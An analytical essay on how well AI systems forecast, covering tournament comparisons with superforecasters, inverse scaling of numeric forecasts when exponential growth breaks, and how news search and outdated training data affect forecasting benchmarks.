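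Copying can't explain the result for Cassi's system, however. It scored 76.6, while even copying the market price on the day forecasts were due would have scored only 72.3. The superforecasters saw the same prices and scored 75.6. Both seem to have added something to the market's forecast, although the evidence for Cassi's system is weaker than it looks. Dominus tested 527 entries and, after correcting for the number of tests, found none that beat the price it was shown. He argues that Cassi's system deserves a separate test because the institute had singled it out beforehand. But it was singled out for topping the same leaderboard, so luck could have contributed to both its selection and its test result.

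Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, so the bots couldn't have copied them. But they could still have used public market prices, which the AI system in the Financial Times's Federal Reserve backtest also relied on.

### What average scores can show about rare conditions

Even if a fair comparison showed the bots tied with humans overall, the bots could still be weaker under non-routine conditions. If ten of the 99 Metaculus questions were non-routine, scoring 20 points lower on each would reduce the bots' average by only about 2 points, which they could make up on the other 89 questions.

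The spring average is good evidence that the best bots, as a team, don't often fail badly where professionals succeed. If the bots gave 1% to an outcome that the professionals gave 30%, and it happened, the bots would lose 340 points on that question and 3.4 points on the overall average. A handful of such errors would have visibly lowered the average unless the professionals made similar ones. But a moderate weakness, or one that appears only in conditions the tournament didn't include, could easily go unnoticed.

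Scores broken down by how novel or volatile the conditions were would be more informative than any average, but neither ForecastBench nor Metaculus seems to have published them. The closest substitute is Dominus's analysis of 423,396 resolved forecasts, sorted by how far the market price was from 50%. Relative to the market, forecasters did best where the price was near 50%. The difference between the most and least certain questions was 0.035 in Brier score for the average entry, and 0.013 for the 90 strongest.

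This may not show that AI systems cope well with uncertainty, because the score is relative to the market, and a price near 50% contains little information and is easier to match. Uncertain questions also differ from non-routine ones. An election between two familiar parties can be close even when polls are as reliable as usual. Conversely, if traders had judged the EU sanctions question as the agent did, the price would have been about 95%, and Dominus's method would have grouped it with the nearly certain questions, where it would have been hard to notice among a very large number of correct forecasts.

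The benchmark's format also hides some errors. ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions, as Good Judgment points out, so forecasts on it can't be used to measure how far a system would overshoot. The institute plans to add quantile questions, along with its new superforecaster round.

### AI progress, where people failed too

Forecasts of AI progress are closer to a test of non-routine conditions, because the recent past has been a poor guide in this field and forecasters have had several years to notice. People have forecast it badly. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, including superforecasters and subject experts, to forecast developments in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both groups had underestimated AI progress.

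Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that AI forecasters now make the same mistake. His example is a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave a 5% chance of AI solving a Millennium Problem that year. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven mathematics problems in 2000, and people had solved only one by the time of the forecast. That is a base rate of about 4% a year, so a forecaster who anchored on it would have said something close to 5%. Alexander doesn't explain how the forecasters arrived at their figure.

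The forecast now looks badly wrong, although that depends on what counts as a solution. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal AI system had solved the problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. It published a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. Three days later, the Clay institute said the problem had "apparently been settled".

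In October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the written proof doesn't match the Lean code. In one step examined in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), the written proof claims a stronger estimate than the code establishes, so the computer check doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a real solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

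A claim about another of the seven problems has stronger support. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and no person has read all of it. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that the organisation that develops Lean and the group that supports its mathematics library certified both the statement and the proof the day after the announcement.

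UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize* reports that the institute was still undecided in early December. It adds that people had verified the Navier–Stokes solution with less confidence than the Riemann proof. The institute's rules require two years in print and general acceptance among mathematicians. A question about a correct proof that AI helped to find should resolve Yes for 2026, and a 5% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.90. A question about AI working alone would depend on the Navier–Stokes proof. Questions that required a prize or a journal article would still be open.

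Other forecasts show how much a question's wording matters. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. This appears to have happened the following year. In June 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, but that question requires the AI to operate independently and the solution to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. Only 17 people had answered it.

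One missed forecast is weak evidence, and the longer record of underestimates is also weaker evidence than it seems. All AI capabilities tend to advance together, so dozens of wrong forecasts may reflect a single mistake about the speed of the whole field, a possibility Alexander mentions. Forecasters also haven't always been too low. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that in 2025 they were about right on benchmark scores, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public concern with AI.

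The example also can't show that people and machines are equally weak, which would require comparing their forecasts on the same AI questions, across enough separate developments to average out luck. Even if their errors matched, the models could have picked them up from people, because they are trained on human writing and are often given human forecasts before making their own. Changing the prompt doesn't seem to help much. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that when users ask an AI forecaster to assume rapid progress, it raises all its estimates for AI without working out what would follow.

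AI progress also illustrates only one kind of error. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity skills on which the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Some forecasters would have come closer if they had extrapolated the existing trend. Expecting too little change in a fast-growing field is an error close to level persistence, and people and machines may well share it. Trend persistence would have looked like good judgment here because the growth continued.

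## The view that more capable models do worse when rapid growth breaks

Merrill and colleagues found that more capable language models made worse forecasts than less capable ones when fast growth stopped. If that holds generally, better models will not remove the weakness and may increase it. All three researchers work at the Forecasting Research Institute, and they also criticize the yes-or-no format of the institute's own ForecastBench.

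Inverse scaling means that more capable models do worse on a task. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reported 11 datasets from a public contest that show this pattern. One proposed cause is that models tend to repeat memorised text instead of following the instructions in the prompt. *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2023) then found that the largest models do well again on some of these tasks. Merrill and colleagues saw no such recovery in their results.

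### How the study measures inverse scaling

Merrill and colleagues compared 29 models from seven companies, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. They took each model's general capability from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many standard tests. In each experiment they ranked the models by capability and by accuracy, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. For rankings without ties, the formula is

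ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the rankings are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A negative value therefore means inverse scaling. Suppose that, of four models, the two most capable rank third and fourth for accuracy and the other two rank first and second. Each d is then 2 or −2, and ρ is 1 − 96/60 = −0.6.

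Merrill and colleagues measured accuracy by the average CRPS of forecasts with five quantiles, from p10 to p90. The correlation depends only on how the models rank, so it does not measure how much worse the more capable ones do.

### The strategy game

In one experiment, models read a report on a strategy game between computer players as it stood at turn 60, then forecast six quantities for each civilisation, such as its treasury and its number of cities. The correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.67 for forecasts 30 turns ahead and −0.42 (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02) for forecasts 210 turns ahead.

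Four of the six quantities often decline. The treasury fell more than 40% from its peak in 91% of cases, and territory, population and number of cities declined in 35% to 48%. At the longest horizon, all four had negative correlations: −0.46 for treasury, −0.36 for territory, −0.12 for population and −0.10 for cities. The correlations were positive for the number of technologies, which cannot fall, and the overall score, which rarely does. Only the treasury result was statistically significant by itself. Merrill and colleagues put the probability of this split arising by chance at 1 in 64, but acknowledge in an appendix that the true probability is higher because forecasts about the same game tend to have correlated errors.

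The interval of −0.72 to −0.02 also covers only the uncertainty from the choice of models, because Merrill and colleagues resampled the models and kept the questions fixed. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), which describes the benchmark, lists only 11 games behind its numeric questions. A different set of games could have changed the result by more than the interval suggests.

Capability explains only part of the differences between models. Averaged over all horizons, Gemini 2.5 Pro had about twice the error of o3, although the two have the same capability score. No group of models was clearly good at the longest horizon. Lee and colleagues express errors as a share of a fixed range for each quantity, and nine selected models averaged 0.639 at 210 turns. A forecast that spread probability evenly over the range would have scored at most 0.33 for any outcome inside it. In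 a pilot, ten people who answered 24 of the questions did about as well as such a forecast, but Lee and colleagues consider the pilot too small for a comparison with the models.

### Simulated epidemics and a linear control

The game has many features that could confuse a model, so Merrill and colleagues also simulated 50 epidemics. Each started with a few infected people in a population of between 100,000 and one million. New infections grew roughly exponentially, and between day 70 and day 149 an intervention cut transmission by 30% to 70%. The models received the first 60 days as numbers, with no hint that they described a disease, and forecast up to 210 days ahead. The correlation was −0.62 (95% interval −0.83 to −0.26).

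Some of the epidemics stopped growing because the virus ran out of people to infect, not because of the intervention. Before the intervention, each infected person infected between 1.5 and 4 others on average. With the parameter ranges that Merrill and colleagues give, about three quarters of the interventions would leave that number above 1 in a population with little immunity, which is enough for cases to keep growing. Many of the series are therefore closer to the measles case, in which the trend turns while the process stays the same, than to a pure regime change.

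As a control, the models forecast series that grew in a straight line, dropped suddenly and then resumed growing. More capable models did better on these, with a correlation of +0.61 (+0.30 to +0.82). They also did better when the drop was permanent (+0.70). The paper reports the temporary-drop result inconsistently, giving +0.52 in one appendix and calling it null in another, but none of these versions shows inverse scaling.

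A crash alone therefore doesn't seem to produce the effect. The likely reason is that errors can be much larger when growth is exponential. A series that grows by 2 units a step is 420 units higher after 210 steps, while one that grows by 5% a step is about 28,000 times larger. A model that detects exponential growth and continues it can be wrong by far more than a model that misses the pattern. The lack of labels made this worse, since a forecaster who knew the numbers counted infected people would have expected a ceiling.

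Merrill and colleagues did not test models on exponential growth that continues. They argue that such a test would add little because it would probably show no effect. Their results suggest otherwise, since more capable models did much better at short horizons, before most of the growth had broken. If these models also do better when growth lasts, the choice between models depends on how often growth breaks, and an experiment in which it always breaks can't show which model to choose.

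### Model size and post-training in Llama 3.1

The 29 models differ in many ways besides capability, so Merrill and colleagues varied size and training directly, using the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. Each size comes as a base model, which only continues text, and an "instruct" model, further trained to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. Each of the four models continued the same 100 simulated epidemics ten times. The table shows their errors 210 steps ahead.

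| Size | Median error, base | Median error, instruct | Series where the instruct error was at least ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 190 | 230 | 41% |
| 405 billion | 680 | 23,000 | 63% |

Both size and post-training increased the error, and together they increased it far more than either did alone. At the smaller size, post-training hardly changed the median error but made many forecasts much worse. At the larger size, it raised the median error too. Some forecasts were so extreme that the large instruct model's mean error was about 10⁵⁴, although the simulated populations had at most one million people. Sixteen steps ahead, the four models' median errors were still close together.

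This is the best evidence that capability itself plays a part, but the instruct models received only a string of numbers, without instructions or the chat format Meta had trained them to use, and may behave differently in normal use. Post-training also combines several procedures, and the experiment can't show which one worsens the forecasts. As a control, all four models continued 100 linear series, with median errors between 5 and 7. These series contained no crash, so they differ from the main test in both the shape of the growth and whether it breaks. Merrill and colleagues cite an earlier study by Gruver and colleagues, in which the chat version of Llama 2 also forecast numerical series worse than the base version.

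### COVID-19, house prices, hyperinflation and measles

Merrill and colleagues then used historical data, again as unlabelled numbers.

| Data | Series | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases, up to 210 days ahead | 60 countries | −0.54 | −0.78 to −0.19 |
| House prices, 36 months ahead | 19 US metropolitan areas | −0.67 | −0.82 to −0.40 |
| Consumer prices in hyperinflations, 12 to 48 months ahead | 12 episodes | −0.59 | −0.82 to −0.25 |
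| Measles cases, 2 weeks ahead | 1,339 seasons in individual states | +0.64 | +0.33 to +0.85 |
| Measles cases, 20 weeks ahead | the same | −0.41 | −0.69 to −0.03 |

Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because they knew the growth had broken. They acknowledge that such data can't show how often models fail in real use. The series are also not independent tests, since the housing histories all end in December 2005 and the 19 areas therefore largely reflect a single national crash.

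The measles data avoid the selection problem. They include every season from 1928 to 1962 in every state with adequate records and a peak of at least 50 weekly cases, whether the outbreak was mild or severe. The models received 12 weeks of data, starting from the late-summer low, and forecast up to 20 weeks ahead. More capable models were more accurate 2 weeks ahead, lost their advantage by about 8 weeks ahead, and did worse from 12 weeks ahead onward.

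However, the measles result depends heavily on a few models. Without the three entries from the French company Mistral, the correlation at 16 weeks weakens from −0.40 to −0.20 and is no longer significant. Two of those entries are the same model under different names. Merrill and colleagues respond with a test that keeps only one randomly chosen model from each family of related releases. They repeated it 10,000 times, and the correlation was negative every time, with a median of −0.41.

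To check whether disease data in general cause the effect, they also tested influenza, which grows less explosively. The correlation was +0.14 on modern American data and +0.22 on historical epidemics, and neither was significant. These results fit their earlier prediction that only fast growth at risk of breaking would produce inverse scaling. The support is weak, though, because the historical test included only seven models and the modern test can't rule out a small inverse effect.

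### The cost of a high p90

When the five quantiles are scored separately, more capable models lose accuracy mainly at the upper end. For the four game quantities that often decline, the correlation between capability and accuracy at p90 went from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest. For measles it went from +0.63 at 2 weeks to −0.44 at 16 weeks. The p10 correlations changed comparatively little. More capable models raised the upper end of their forecasts to follow the growth, which made them less accurate when the outcome was low. They also gave wider ranges, so they were not overconfident in the usual sense of giving too narrow a range.

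A high p90 can be expensive and still be right. Suppose that an epidemic will either break, leaving 80 cases, or continue to 900. Forecaster A puts the p90 at 130 and forecaster B puts it at 1,000. Their pinball losses are:

| Forecaster | p90 | Loss if growth breaks (80 cases) | Loss if growth continues (900 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 130 | 0.1 × 50 = 5 | 0.9 × 770 = 693 |
| B | 1,000 | 0.1 × 920 = 92 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 |

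If q is the chance of a break, the two have equal expected losses when

5q + 693(1 − q) = 92q + 10(1 − q)

which gives q = 683/770, or about 89%. B's p90 is the better one unless a break is more likely than that. Yet in any single epidemic that breaks, A's loss is about 18 times smaller. A dataset in which growth always breaks will therefore favour A, even if B judged the risk correctly. That is the difficulty with the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation results.

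This defence doesn't cover every high forecast. If forecaster C puts the p90 at 10,000, C's loss is 992 after a break and 910 if growth continues, higher than A's in both cases. The defence therefore depends on whether the capable models resemble B or C, which the correlations don't show.

Merrill and colleagues provide some evidence in an appendix, where they count how often outcomes were below each model's p90. This should happen 90% of the time, but on average it happened 61% of the time for the four game quantities at the longest horizon and 21% of the time for measles at 16 weeks. Even the upper end of most measles forecasts was too low. More capable models came closer to 90% in both domains, with correlations of +0.53 and +0.54, and in this respect they resemble B.

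Their poor average scores must then come from series in which the p90 was far too high. Merrill and colleagues attribute most of the loss in score to ordinary seasons with few cases, which they describe as more common. But for measles, they count 79% of outcomes above the average model's p90, which fits better with a smaller number of very large overshoots.

There is direct evidence of such overshoots. Five models had an average error above 100,000 cases at 20 weeks, and Merrill and colleagues left them out of one chart. At 16 weeks, the Mistral models had averages of around 400. If a model had an error of 400 on every other series, a single error of about 134 million cases would raise its average to 100,000. DeepSeek-V3 had one of the extreme averages and was in the lower third of the capability ranking, so these failures weren't confined to the most capable models.

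In the game, some models also set the lower end of the range too high. Lee and colleagues report that about half of treasury outcomes fell below the stated p10 at the longest horizons, when only a tenth should have. Across the four game quantities that often decline, the share of outcomes below p10 was unrelated to capability. Weaker and stronger models thus both seem to allow too little for a collapse, while the most extreme extrapolation of growth adds further error.

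### Why yes-or-no scores show the opposite

On the game's yes-or-no questions, more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.45. Because these questions differed from the numeric ones, Merrill and colleagues also converted numeric forecasts into yes-or-no forecasts. For each of the four quantities that often decline, they calculated the probability that a forecast implied for an outcome above the median, and scored that probability with the Brier score. The correlation was then +0.50, compared with −0.51 when the same forecasts were scored with CRPS.

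This is possible because a forecaster can be right about how likely growth is to continue but badly wrong about how far it will go. Suppose there is an 80% chance that growth breaks at 80 cases and a 20% chance that it reaches 900. A cautious forecaster assigns a 95% chance to 80 cases and 5% to 900. A bolder one assigns an 80% chance to 80 cases and 20% to 10,000.

The bold forecaster gives exactly the right probability that there will be more than 100 cases. Its expected Brier score is 0.16, compared with 0.1825 for the cautious forecaster. CRPS adds up the Brier scores at every threshold, and these same scores apply at all 820 thresholds between 80 and 900. The cautious forecast adds no error above 900, so its expected CRPS is about 150. The bold forecast still gives a 20% chance of exceeding each threshold from 900 to 10,000, but the outcome never exceeds 900. This adds 0.04 at each of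 those 9,100 thresholds, or 364 in total, and brings its expected CRPS to about 495.

In the measles data, Merrill and colleagues repeated the yes-or-no test at nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes. At 16 weeks, more capable models did better at all nine, with correlations between +0.28 and +0.55, but worse on CRPS, with a correlation of −0.40. Since CRPS is the Brier score added up over all thresholds, their extra error must come mainly from thresholds above almost all the case counts that occurred.

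How much this matters depends on the decision. A hospital that wants to know whether cases will exceed its number of beds needs a forecast for only one threshold, and the more capable models give the better answer if outbreaks regularly reach that level. But a hospital that orders enough supplies to cover the 90th-percentile forecast could waste a great deal of money by relying on those models. Merrill and colleagues recommend that benchmarks score the whole distribution or test thresholds far into the upper tail.

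### What changed when models knew the subject

The models may have failed only because their prompts didn't explain what the numbers meant. Adding a general warning that "the current trend may or may not continue" weakened the negative correlation between capability and performance for house prices, to −0.26. The warning helped little for hyperinflation (−0.50) and did not help for COVID-19 (−0.60).

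Naming the subject had more varied results. When Merrill and colleagues told the models the country and start date of a COVID-19 series, the correlation rose from −0.49 to +0.39. For house prices it rose by 0.86 and became positive. It rose by 0.36 for measles and 0.24 for the simulated epidemics, and did not change for hyperinflation.

The COVID-19 and housing improvements may partly reflect memory. Much has been written about both events, so a model that knows the place and date may recall what happened next. Such recall would not help with a new epidemic. A second measles experiment largely avoids this problem, because the prompt said only that the series showed a communicable disease in a population. Among the 23 models with enough usable answers, that one general sentence removed most of the inverse relation at 20 weeks, where the correlation went from −0.50 to −0.08, but little of it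 at 12 weeks, where the correlation went from −0.49 to −0.39.

The hyperinflation errors are the hardest to explain by missing knowledge. Merrill and colleagues asked four models what had been happening in the economy in each of the 12 episodes, and 46 of the 48 answers correctly identified the inflationary crisis. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned a possible currency reform in its Brazilian forecast but still followed the trend, which shows that such knowledge can have little effect on a forecast. Its median was seven million times too high, so the error was not limited to p90. A monthly growth factor 39% too high would compound to an error of about that size over 48 months, the longest horizon in the hyperinflation data.

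The agent that forecast further EU sanctions made a similar mistake when it named the reason for a pause and then dismissed it. A model's written reasoning may also have little influence on its forecast. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) found that a small forecasting model's answers were largely fixed before it began to reason. Forecasts extracted from the model's internal activity were also better calibrated than the ones it stated. If Claude Opus 4.6 works in the same way, its remark about currency reform may have had no effect on its Brazilian forecast. This is a guess, because the paper studied other models and the Brazilian forecast is a single response.

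### Objections about reasoning, other causes and scale

Most modern models can reason at length before they answer, but Merrill and colleagues set reasoning to the minimum in every test except the game. They point out that the game shows a stronger effect among the 11 models that reasoned by default (−0.56, compared with −0.42 for all models), although with so few models the result is not statistically significant (p = 0.073). They also repeated part of the measles test with extended reasoning for three of the most capable models, on 300 series each, and errors at 16 and 20 weeks hardly changed. Those series were labelled, and nobody has repeated the COVID-19, housing or hyperinflation tests with extended reasoning, so reasoning might still help a model recognise unlabelled growth that can't last.

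The correlation with capability could also reflect differences between companies. When Merrill and colleagues adjusted for the company, the correlation for the four game quantities that often decline strengthened from −0.51 to −0.76. It was −0.80 among OpenAI's ten models (p = 0.008) and −0.82 among Anthropic's five, though the Anthropic result could easily be chance with so few models (p = 0.13). Together with the Llama experiment, these results make it unlikely that one company's training methods explain the whole correlation.

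The objection about scale is more serious, because when errors are measured in raw case counts, a few explosive forecasts can determine a model's average. Merrill and colleagues consider this appropriate, since a huge overshoot is the failure they want to detect. They did rescale the hyperinflation errors, and inverse scaling also appeared in the game when they normalised the scores. For the Llama models, the effects of size and post-training still compounded each other when they compared errors on a logarithmic scale. They don't report such a comparison across all the models for measles or the simulated epidemics, so it isn't clear whether more capable models do worse on most of these series or only on a few.

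The choice of scale can change which forecast scores better. When errors are counted in raw numbers, forecaster C's p90 of 10,000 does worse than A's p90 of 130 whether growth breaks or continues. On a logarithmic scale, C's loss is 0.48 if growth breaks and 0.24 if it continues, while A's losses are 0.05 and 1.74, so C has the lower expected loss unless the chance of a break exceeds about 77%. Someone who pays for every unnecessary hospital bed should care about the raw error, but the logarithmic error may be more useful for judging whether an outbreak will involve dozens or thousands of people.

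### A newer test in the same game

In June 2026 the study was still under review, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It used a modified version of the same strategy game, asked for the same five quantiles, and tested 11 models with reasoning turned on, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are newer than any model in the original study.

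Their score measures improvement over a simple extrapolation of the last two snapshots of the game. A score of 0 means no improvement and 1 means a perfect forecast. All 11 models beat the extrapolation, with scores between 0.03 and 0.37. More capable models generally did better. The rank correlation between this score and a general index from the company Artificial Analysis was about +0.84, nearly the opposite of what Merrill and colleagues found at long horizons.

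Newer models with time to reason may have overcome the problem, but the scoring could also explain the difference. Li and colleagues use a logarithmic scale for treasury and population, and limit how much a very bad set of forecasts can lower the score. Both choices reduce the penalty for the overshoots that drove the earlier result. Their score also combines two horizons and many quantities, including some that can't grow explosively. They also changed the game's rules so that wars end more easily, which may have made collapses rarer.

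Using raw errors to rescore the forecasts that Li and colleagues collected could distinguish between these explanations. If more capable models still did better for treasury and population at the longest horizons, the improvement would probably be real. If they did worse, they would still be making explosive forecasts that the original scoring hid.

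## Whether current news makes up for outdated training

When a language model misses a break in a pattern, it may have lacked the relevant news or misjudged it. Search results should correct only the first error. Both errors appeared in earlier examples. Models changed their Bank of Korea forecasts once they could search, while the EU sanctions agent found the decisive fact and overrode it.

A model can search for news, judge what it finds well, and still make a wrong forecast. The search may have missed a decisive page, a key fact may not have been published, or the outcome may have been unlikely.

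### How accuracy falls as training data age

*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) used Daily Oracle, a benchmark built automatically from daily news, to measure the effect of old training data. Each day a program picks six articles, and a language model writes two true-or-false and two multiple-choice questions about each, as if the event were still to come. A filter then removes weak questions. Eight models, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several small open models, answered without search 31,510 questions about events from January 2020 to December 2024.

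Over the five years, average accuracy fell from 64.68% to 50.74% on true-or-false questions and from 58.30% to 51.69% on multiple-choice questions. These are drops of 13.9 and 6.6 percentage points, which Dai and colleagues report as relative declines of 21.55% and 11.33%. They counted refusals to answer as errors, which partly explains why the model Mixtral 8x7B fell to 36% on true-or-false questions, where guessing would average 50%. Accuracy still declines over time when they exclude refusals.

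Much of this decline occurs because models can recall earlier events but must forecast later ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a training cutoff of April 2024, so its 81% accuracy on true-or-false questions from 2020 mostly reflects events it could have read about. Its accuracy on questions from 2024 was 64%. The change in accuracy after a model's cutoff is more relevant to forecasting, but the results are mixed. GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy fell by 18.5% per year after its cutoff, compared with 4.2% per year before. Its true-or-false accuracy fell more slowly after the cutoff (2.0% per year) than before (5.8%).

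Dai and colleagues then added retrieval, but it did not remove the downward trend. A keyword search supplied up to 512 words from each of five articles, all published before the outcome. Mixtral improved as the articles became more recent. Llama 3 8B sometimes did worse with old articles than with none, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with retrieval than without it, possibly because of irrelevant articles.

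Even when the prompt contained the article that gave the answer, most models' accuracy declined over time, though it was around 90%. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models' internal representations were out of date and that developers need to keep retraining them. A simpler possible explanation is that models could use both memory and the article for an event in 2020, but only the article for one in late 2024. Either way, the decline isn't evidence that models misjudge signs of a coming break, because the article stated the outcome.

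### What search adds for recent models

All eight of those models date from 2024 or earlier. Wang and colleagues ran a more recent test with FABench, the backtest that includes the Bank of Korea question. It has 287 questions in nine fields, from finance to weather, all posed as of 1 July 2026, with a median of 62 days to the deadline. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and two smaller Qwen models each answered in four settings. The scores below are averages over these eight models, on the 100-point index where answering 50% every time earns 50.

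| Setting | What the agent can read | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | The question and its background | 53.0 |
| Archive | 20.1 million news pages saved before 1 July, and 684 Wikipedia articles as they stood then | 55.7 |
| Screened web | Live search results that pass a date check | 56.5 |
| Both | Archive and screened web | 56.4 |

The date check is necessary because an old web page may contain newer text. A separate language model takes the current version of each page, removes menus, advertisements and links to other stories, and judges whether the remaining text was public before 1 July. This model isn't given the question or the answer, so it can't favour pages that point to the right outcome. If the text contains later information or its timing is unclear, the agent never sees the page. The program also blocks prediction-market sites so that agents can't copy prices.

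In the screened-web runs, the reviewer rejected 16.0% of 302,561 pages for disclosing later information. Wang and colleagues had it recheck 3,087 pages with more reasoning, and it reached the same decision on 95.7% of them. Only 14 pages that it had first accepted were then judged to disclose later information. The archive, which contains no later pages, provided about four fifths of the gain from search, so such leaks can't explain most of that gain.

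Every model improved with both sources, by an average of 3.4 points. The average Brier score fell from about 0.221 to 0.190. Models that read more pages tended to gain more (rank correlation 0.83, though across only eight models). Kimi K3 gained 5.8 points, while Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate model without tools, read less than one page per question and gained 2.4.

Search also brought most of the models close to prediction markets. On 54 questions that matched a Polymarket contract, all eight models scored below the market price without search, by 1.8 to 10.8 points. With both sources, six of them scored between 1.8 points below and 2.7 points above it. This is good evidence that missing news accounted for much of the models' disadvantage against traders.

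The benefit varied by field, however. Technology forecasts improved by 6.3 points on average and finance forecasts by 4.3, but geopolitics forecasts got worse by 0.7. Wang and colleagues suggest that coverage of geopolitics before the forecast date was mostly commentary and competing predictions. The decline would fit the critics' view that geopolitics is especially hard for machines, but there were only 15 geopolitics questions.

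### The questions that search did not fix

Wang and colleagues also sorted the questions by whether the models' average Brier score was better or worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50%.

| | Better than 0.25 with both sources | Worse than 0.25 with both sources |
|---|---|---|
| **Better than 0.25 without search** | 159 | 11 |
| **Worse than 0.25 without search** | 41 | 76 |

Search corrected the models' forecasts on 41 of the 117 questions on which they had done badly, and misled them on 11 others. On 76 questions, about a quarter of the benchmark, the models did worse than a constant forecast of 50% both with and without search. On 28 of these, no model beat that forecast.

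Even a forecaster with perfect judgment would score worse than a 50% forecast on many questions, so this is weaker evidence of poor judgment than it looks. Suppose a calibrated forecaster always gives 75% to the answer it thinks more likely. It will be wrong a quarter of the time, scoring 0.56 on each of those questions, and its average Brier score will be 0.1875, almost the same as the models' 0.190. A calibrated forecaster whose confidence varied more could have the same average and be wrong more often. If the news didn't settle the outcome, good judgment could therefore produce about as many bad results as the models had with search, which was 87, or 30% of all questions.

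Calibration provides a more direct check. Wang and colleagues divided the forecasts into ten ranges and measured the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. The gap was 0.058 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.110 for Claude Opus 5.5. With 287 forecasts spread evenly over ten ranges, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an average gap of about 0.06 by chance. GPT-6 Astra's result shows no clear miscalibration, while Claude Opus 5.5's gap is nearly twice what chance would produce. Wang and colleagues don't report results separately for questions where a pattern broke, so neither figure shows how the models did on those questions.

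The models also seem to have gained little from having two sources. Wang and colleagues compared each model's forecast from both sources with its forecasts from each source alone, in 1,308 cases where all three scores differed. The combined forecast was the best of the three 32% of the time and the worst 32% of the time, close to the one-third expected if it were no different from the other two. The models apparently didn't identify the more useful source for each question.

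### How news can mislead a forecaster

Wang and colleagues read the research records for eight questions to find out what went wrong, and described three kinds of error. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, found similar errors in older models. They tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 150 prediction-market questions from January to July 2025, with and without ten news snippets from before each question was created.

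The hardest error to correct is following a consensus that proves wrong. For the question about *Moana*'s opening weekend, search returned industry forecasts well above the threshold, which supported the models' high probabilities. Searching longer might only have found more articles with the same view. Ten articles that repeat one estimate contain little more information than a single article, but a model may treat them as ten confirmations.

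Following a consensus can be reasonable, but some models gave *Moana* probabilities close to 0.99, which would be justified only if such a consensus failed about one time in a hundred. Relying on consensus is especially risky when a pattern is about to break, because most published forecasts may still assume that it will continue, and a model that reads them would repeat the error. One film isn't enough to estimate how often that happens.

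Models can also give too much weight to rumours. Another FABench question was whether India's space agency would launch Gaganyaan G1, an uncrewed test flight, by 15 September, which it did not. No model put the probability above 0.40 when it had only the archive, but four put it between 0.50 and 0.75 when they had only the screened web. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 relied on a launch window relayed on social media, although the programme's head had since said the launch would be at the end of 2026 or later. With both sources, only the two Qwen models stayed above 0.30.

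Karkar and Chopra describe a similar case, in which a model was asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. Without news, the model answered no with a confidence of 0.85. After it read headlines that such tariffs were "likely", it answered yes with a confidence of 0.65. The tariffs did not exceed 150% by the deadline.

Another error is to apply correct evidence to the wrong thing. One FABench question was whether the US Mint would release a coin with Donald Trump's likeness by 15 September. The models found that a gold coin would take months to produce and applied this timetable to every Trump coin. No model given both sources assigned a probability above 0.35. The Mint then released a $1 coin on an unannounced fast track. Better reading would therefore have justified more uncertainty, but not necessarily a confident yes.

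Karkar and Chopra found a cruder version of this error when they asked a model whether applications to MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. After searching, the model took the name to mean the Mid-America Trucking Show and changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

Recent news can lead a model to give too little weight to longer experience, which Karkar and Chopra call recency bias. One model first answered that the S&P 500 would not be above 6,050 on 13 June 2025. After reading headlines about record highs, it changed its answer to yes, with a confidence of 0.54. The model assumed the trend would continue, but its confidence was barely above one half, so the example is weak evidence of a serious error.

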